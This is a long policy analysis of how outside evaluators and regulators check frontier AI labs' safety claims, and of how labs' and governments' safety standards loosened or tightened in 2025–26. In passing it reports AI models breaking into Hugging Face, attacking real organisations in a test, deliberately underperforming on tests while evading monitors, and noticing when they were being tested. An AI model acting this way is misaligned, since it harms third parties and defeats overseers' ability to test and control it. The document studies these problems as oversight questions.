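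On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. Those people said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026: *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not yet found that either company broke the Act. If it fines one of them for an escape, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would then have to decide at what point a model moves from testing to the market.

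## Who checks a lab's evidence, and on whose terms?

The European Commission can order a lab to hand over documents and open its models to testing. Most other outsiders who check a lab's evidence need the lab's permission, so the lab has a say in what they learn and what they can publish.

The value of such a check depends on who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, who can edit or delay the report, and what happens if the checker objects. The table compares four arrangements on these five terms. For OpenAI, it shows the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of four organisations to which OpenAI agreed to give access.

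| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Evaluators under the European Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The British government runs the institute, but each lab decides whether to admit it | The lab, among evaluators who meet the Code's conditions |
| Who pays | Anthropic provides equipment and offices, and says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | The British government | Evaluators may not depend on the lab for money |
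| What they see | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs | Whatever the lab agrees to, often a model before release | After release, the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Who can edit or delay | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and bars results on models it uses only internally | Depends on the agreement with each lab | The lab can normally delay publication by 30 business days at most |
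| If they object | METR can say in public that a redaction is unjustified | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee | The institute can't compel access | The lab may not retaliate for publication |

### Why evaluators moved into the labs

Labs used to give outside testers a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it invited outside tests of deception, hacking and help with laboratory work, among other things.

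Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during development, so testing the release version could not have prevented it. The danger also depends on how the lab works, such as whether it monitors every place its staff use the model, and an evaluator can't learn that by sending the model questions.

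METR tried a broader approach in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

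### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began keeping this promise in October, when it gave six METR employees company laptops and desks and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, but with less access and narrower rights to publish.

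METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can demand redactions only in categories set beforehand. These include customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of the models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But Anthropic decides what falls into each category, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out.

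On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so the terms were looser for the company than those announced three weeks earlier, though METR may have done this work under a separate agreement. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

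This result is worse for readers than the spring report, even though METR had more access. The more access evaluators have to a company, the more of their evidence will consist of its most valuable secrets. Better access can therefore make their conclusions more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

The assessment did tell the public something it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was a speed-up just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration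 of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out doubts that the company had expressed in private.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

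Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, then asked for the full text on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the missing information could speed up other AI developers, but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

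Byrne (2026) answered the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing the material, but argued that it could still show the committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December.

Byrne is right that a reason to keep something from competitors isn't automatically a reason to keep it from a legislature. But Anthropic's worry is partly about safety, because a leaked method for speeding up AI research could also help less careful developers, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. That risk would be easier to manage if a small government team with secure facilities read the report and advised the committee.

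### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, conversations with employees and the timing of publication.

In the longer of the two pilots whose terms are described here, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. That includes checking whether training rewards such attempts, whether the attempts occur when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind them.

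Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December, and examines how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and use some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

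Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it. This is a serious gap, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company but is still within OpenAI's own structure.

Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before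 any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

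### The dismissal of three researchers

Employees may also hesitate to speak to an evaluator if they fear for their jobs. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

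The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may legitimately punish an employee who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious whichever account is true, because few of them will know exactly what the three were dismissed for. California's whistleblower law may not reassure them, since it protects reports to the authorities and METR is a private nonprofit. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect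 both the employees and the company's secrets. OpenAI's list of approved employees partly provides such a rule, but it also lets the company choose whom the evaluators hear from.

### When a lab says no to a government

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need money from labs, and it has found important problems. In its July test, for example, Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations. But the institute has no legal right to see a model before release.

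On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Five days later, a report emerged that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute for testing. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the news raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

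The institute did test Mythos 5.2 before its release later in the autumn. On 3 December a foreign office minister told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). White's letter the next day said Anthropic greatly valued its work with the institute.

Voluntary access has therefore produced a good deal of evidence, which is still useful even though one model was missed. But the institute can't promise the public that it will test any particular model. A lab could refuse access when it expects bad results, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from a refusal for an innocent reason, such as a tight schedule. There is no evidence that Anthropic refused access to Mythos 5.1 because it expected bad results. A legal duty to grant access would remove this uncertainty about labs' motives.

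### A right to publish

The European Code gives some evaluators firmer rights. Under its safety chapter, published by the European Commission, a lab may not take legal or technical action against independent evaluators who study its models after release, whether for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data. The lab can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

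Thirty business days is about six weeks, long enough to fix many security flaws but also long enough for a lab to launch another model before customers hear about a problem in the last one. Still, an evaluator who knows when the wait will end is in a much better position than one who has to negotiate. The exception is reasonable for findings such as a working method of getting weapons instructions from a model, but a lab could try to apply it too broadly.

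These rights apply to models on the market, so they would not obviously help Transluce publish its results on a model that OpenAI has not released. The lab still selects the evaluators, who must be independent but don't have to be critics of the lab.

### Does dependence soften the findings?

An evaluator who offends a lab may lose access to it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may be negotiating that assessment while it writes its report on the pilot. That would put pressure on even a scrupulous organisation, and the effect might show only in small choices, such as whether to call a weakness "notable" or "serious".

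In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that accounting rules would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

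Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic had published its terms or METR its assessment. METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which one wouldn't expect from a captive evaluator. In May it had also published two versions of a review, the original and one updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make to Anthropic's own report. It explained how the two versions differed, so readers could see how its opinion had changed (METR (2026)). Transluce and Apollo have likewise negotiated the right to explain the limits of their work.

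These are good signs, but they don't show what evaluators left out, and they come from organisations that accepted the labs' terms. A lab might have refused access to an evaluator that demanded the right to publish everything, in which case the public won't see what that evaluator would have reported.

Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which gives it some influence while the company wants customers and legislators to trust it, but METR can't order the company to do anything.

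### A proposal for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a profession of AI auditors, similar to the accountants who check companies' finances. Auditors would use confidential information to verify labs' claims about safety and security. They would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, how its own staff use them and how it makes decisions about safety.

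Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels.

- AAL-1 matches the best practice of the time. They recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They want the leading labs to reach it soon.
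- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels would help readers because "independently assessed" can mean either a few days of testing or months inside a lab. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than earlier evaluations were. But no current audit could rule out that a lab had deliberately misled its auditors in some important way. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change, because a lab can alter a model within days of an audit.

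Several of their recommendations deal with auditors' dependence on labs. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving to or from a lab. Standard contracts would stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

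Some contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits. Somebody without a stake in the auditing business should therefore help write the standards. The case for auditing still stands, and these organisations know better than most where auditors' current access falls short. A larger problem is that labs have little reason to accept strict terms unless customers, insurers or governments insist, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy.

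### Checkers who don't need an invitation

Drug regulators get their evidence on different terms. A company that wants the FDA's approval generally has to submit data on individual patients, which lets the agency's statisticians run their own analyses. Inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trials and compare the hospitals' records with what the company submitted. Under the Good Laboratory Practice rules, they can also inspect the laboratories that tested the drug on animals.

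Companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, but the agency can still refuse a company and remain its regulator. A company that dislikes its reviewers can't take its application to another American agency. An AI lab, by contrast, can withdraw access even from an evaluator it doesn't pay. This suggests that a lab's power to choose and dismiss its evaluators is a bigger problem than the evaluators' financial dependence.

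Even with full access, an agency may overrule its own experts, as the FDA did with Relenza. The access still allowed someone the company hadn't chosen to write a record that others could later compare with the decision.

The Commission's new powers bring Europe closer to this system. Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the labs. If the EU chose and paid these teams, a lab could not decline to invite them back, as it can with METR. The teams could also build up knowledge of a company that an agency can't get from occasional document requests.

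The main obstacle would be finding enough people. Putting a team the size of Apollo's in each of the seven labs that signed the Code's safety chapter would take 42 people, more than the 38 who worked in the AI Office's safety unit this summer. Permanent teams could also grow too close to the labs they work in, as Bernstein's life-cycle theory predicts, so the EU would need to rotate them. By 15 December, Anthropic plans to publish its ideas on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to keep them independent.

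## Are the standards for AI drifting, and under what pressure?

Labs and regulators should change what evidence they ask for when they learn more about a risk. Drift is a change in the standard that this learning does not explain. It can make the standard stricter or looser, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

### A test for drift

Looking for drift means comparing the evidence people had to supply before and after a change, then asking what anyone learned about the risk in between. If they learned little, the next question is who proposed the change and who gained from it. The answers can help explain drift but can't establish it, because a change that suits a company may also be correct.

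The table applies this test to two changes from drug regulation, one from chemicals, and the main AI changes of 2025 and 2026.

| Change | Before and after | What people had learned about the risk | Who proposed it, and who gained | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's default for new drugs (2026) | Two trials, then one plus other support | More about how drugs act in the body, but not how many late-stage drugs work | FDA leaders; companies, and patients if the drugs work | Looser, partly learning |
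| Cancer tests in mice (1997) | A study of up to two years, then a six-month option | Nobody had validated the short test | Industry and regulators; companies | Looser, drift |
| Europe's limit for BPA (2023) | Mainly industry studies, then academic findings on immune cells | New results in mice | The food safety authority; consumers, if the effect is harmful | Stricter, mostly learning |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Tests for persuasion, then none; a new allowance for rivals | No finding that the risks had shrunk | OpenAI; OpenAI | Looser, drift |
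| Anthropic's ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Protection against sophisticated insiders, then an exemption for them | Perhaps that insiders are hard to stop | Anthropic, shortly before it had to comply; Anthropic | Looser, probably drift |
| European Code (2024–25) | Draft indicators of compliance, then case-by-case reports | Nothing clear | The chairs, after comments; model providers | Looser, cause unclear |
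| California and New York laws (2025) | Outside evaluation compulsory in drafts, then optional | Nothing to suggest that it was less useful | Opponents of the duty; labs | Looser, drift |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (February 2026) | Stop without adequate safeguards, then delay only in certain competitive situations | That thresholds were harder to judge than expected | Anthropic; Anthropic | Looser, mostly drift |
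| Anthropic's CB-2 threshold (May 2026) | Significant help to attackers, then a substitute for world-leading specialists | Anthropic thought the new wording tracked the danger better | Anthropic; Anthropic | Looser, cause unclear |
| OpenAI's monitoring (August 2026) | The riskiest work, then all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give its strongest models tools | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI; the public | Stricter, learning |
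| Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | Training on schedule, then a delay for security and alignment work | No single finding | Anthropic; the public, and Anthropic's rivals | Stricter, cause unclear |

OpenAI no longer needs evidence about persuasion before a release, because it adopted a definition of tracked risks that leaves persuasion out. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only dangers that meet five criteria. One is severity, meaning that the danger could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify, and now handles it through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. It made this change without having learned that the risk was smaller. Fortune (2025) pointed out that studies had found chatbots highly persuasive, although that is not necessarily dangerous.

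### Release dates and rivals

A lab that spends longer on tests gives its competitors time to release first. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers had to examine new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

The framework OpenAI published that month made automated tests the routine check. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Automation is a sensible way to test more models, but the release schedule, as well as the danger, now helped determine what kind of evidence OpenAI collected.

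The same revision lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

Suppose a rival's filters stop 60% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 61% if it judged that attackers would use the rival's model instead. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents labs from endlessly lowering their standards in response to each other, but it lets the least careful lab set the minimum for everyone who adopts such a clause.

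A less conspicuous passage in the framework may matter more than the competitor clause. Whenever OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models. OpenAI must announce when it formally uses the competitor clause, but it has no comparable duty to disclose how much rivals' models influenced an ordinary decision. Its posts about releasing GPT-6 Astra do not invoke the clause.

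By METR's count in December 2025, all twelve published frameworks had provisions for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic has a similar one. Either lab can therefore loosen its voluntary framework, which includes promises that go beyond the law, without changing the text that regulators enforce.

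*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A reorganisation could weaken the evidence of safety even if the framework stays the same, but outsiders can't yet tell whether this one did.

### Anthropic's share offering

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Investors will buy them partly because they expect the company to grow, and delaying a model release would slow that growth.

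Anthropic's outside shareholders will have little say over its safety tests. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Shareholders could not vote to shorten the tests, but they could sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

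The share offering could also make Anthropic more careful about its safety claims. American law lets investors sue over important misstatements in the offering documents, so an exaggerated claim about safeguards could lead to costly lawsuits.

Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed a training run and paused the general release of new frontier models. That is evidence against the idea that the offering had already made the company less cautious, although a reputation for caution may also help sell shares. The day after the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic was a "frustrating company" that sometimes does admirable things at substantial sacrifice and at other times is deeply disappointing.

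### What governments wanted

In April 2025 the American mission to the European Union wrote to the European Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Reject AI Rulebook*. Two months later, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) described how this pressure helped the companies. Some European officials wanted American companies to sign, both to show that the Code was friendly to innovation and to calm relations with Washington, so a company could withhold its signature until it liked the text.

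Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works on AI governance at a nonprofit, were campaigning for a strict Code. They said a few American companies had exclusive access to the latest draft. They also thought the Commission was underestimating its position, because it could adopt the Code even if no one signed it. The final Code kept its rules on external evaluation, so the pressure is much easier to document than its effect.

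American state legislators gave up more, dropping compulsory outside evaluation from two bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, reports that New York's RAISE Act included the requirement at first, but the signed text omitted it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025, a month after experts advising Governor Newsom had recommended outside evaluation, and removed it before the bill became law. Legislators may have worried about cost or a shortage of evaluators, but they had no new reason to think that labs could check themselves.

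Illinois has since approved a bill that requires outside evaluation, so the trend is not uniform. But CSIS finds that the strictest proposals have failed, while laws close to what companies already do have passed. This is roughly what Abraham's theory of corporate bias predicts, since politicians weakened the rules before there was an agency for the industry to capture.

The White House briefly considered placing the burden of proof on labs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the administration was studying an order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June asked companies to give the government early access voluntarily. That month the government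 also used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, so it was willing to impose restrictions without first setting a general standard of evidence.

President Trump's statements about AI varied during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he created a task force on the subject (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026), but by 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). These remarks gave labs little idea of what the government would eventually require, though none of them changed what a lab has to prove.

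The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had more direct consequences. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

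The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Labs rely on that ability for many of their safety claims. A lab that says its safeguards are adequate usually assumes it can monitor the model, update the filters and cut off an abusive customer. If important customers object to such control, a lab will have to choose between making the sale and keeping part of its safety case.

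### Pressure for stricter standards

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Employees have unusual influence because they are expensive to replace and know things about the models that outsiders don't. But the letter asked for government action, so their employers could agree with it without immediately changing their own practices.

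Safety advocates got a quicker response in October, after a draft of Anthropic's proposed federal bill leaked. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that some were "viscerally angry" and argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought it might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

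On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited, among other things, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what evidence Anthropic should have to produce (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Such criticism makes it harder for a lab to withdraw a promise. It may also lead other labs to promise less, since a lab that never promised to pause can't be criticised for breaking that promise.

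Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, which may make politicians less afraid of the industry's money. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

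The most concrete change came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

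On that estimate, the world gains about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. A small effect is plausible, because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and its rivals don't have to wait. But the estimate measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems and learn more about how its models behave, it will start training with better evidence than it would have had in November.

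### Getting used to warnings

Standards can also loosen without anyone pressing for it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and found what she called the "normalisation of deviance", a gradual process in which people come to accept warning signs they would once have found alarming. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

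The space shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers found in tests that a ring would still seal with considerably more damage, and they classified the problem as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Each decision followed NASA's procedures and looked reasonable given the one before.

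The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but they could not prove that the rings would fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that the engineers had to show that night that the flight was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe.

Some of what labs now accept looks similar. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 although the model often considered whether it was being tested, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Both companies disclosed these problems and had other evidence, but neither said how much worse the problems would have to get before it stopped a release. Without such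 a limit, the next model's results only have to look acceptable compared with the last one's.

The labs have not fully normalised the danger from their models. After its models attacked real systems, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, and OpenAI stopped some of its work.

### What policy experts say about capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry influences it. Ezell also worked with Carpenter on the comparison between AI and drug approval.

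The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven thought that officials might defer to companies because of their prestige.

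These are experts' impressions, and 17 interviews can't show how often the influence succeeded. Abraham and Ballinger could compare their interviews with the test results that regulators had received. Nobody has yet done the same for AI, partly because many of the records are confidential. Control of information does fit the evidence from the labs, since companies decide what most outsiders see.

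*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially open to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise seek advice from the companies they are supposed to regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical, noting that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors. This is a good reply to the suspicion that labs want burdensome regulation, but not to Wei's experts, who worried more about weak rules. The paper adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could also try to influence an AI regulator to protect their own work, so the agency could drift towards strictness for reasons unrelated to safety.

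### Were the first standards only guesses?

The labs can reasonably answer that their first policies were early guesses, and that refusing to revise them would mean ignoring evidence. Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. It deliberately left the safeguards for its higher danger levels largely undefined, expecting to fill them in once it knew more. OpenAI also published its first framework well before its models came close to posing the dangers it described.

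Supporters of the short cancer tests made a similar defence, and Abraham and Ballinger's reply suggests a way to judge it. A regulator that was really learning would have looked hardest for the mistake most likely to hurt patients and acted when doubts first appeared.

By that measure, OpenAI's changes in August 2026 count as learning, though it would have been better to learn before its models broke into another company. Within weeks of the break-in, OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. The company told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging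 Face* (2026)).

The competitor clause is much harder to explain as learning. OpenAI had no new evidence that weaker safeguards were safe, and was preparing for the possibility that strict ones would put it at a disadvantage. The loss of compulsory outside evaluation in California and New York also looks more like drift than learning.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause reflected both what it had learned about measuring risk and how hard safeguards are to provide. It had learned that its thresholds were ambiguous. It also argued that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards, but that difficulty does not make a model any less dangerous. An honest way to respond to it is to lower the promise and say that more risk remains. Anthropic partly does this by undertaking to discuss in its risk reports any gaps between its own precautions and those it recommends for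 the whole industry.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is harder to classify. Its 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified strict enough safeguards for such a model. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it could no longer rule out that Astra had done so. It paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls, and it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and released Astra six days later.

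OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while it was already building one, which the rule was meant to prevent. It can argue that it did specify the safeguards, and that a complete halt would have added little once they were in place. Its controls in September were stronger than those it had used in the spring.
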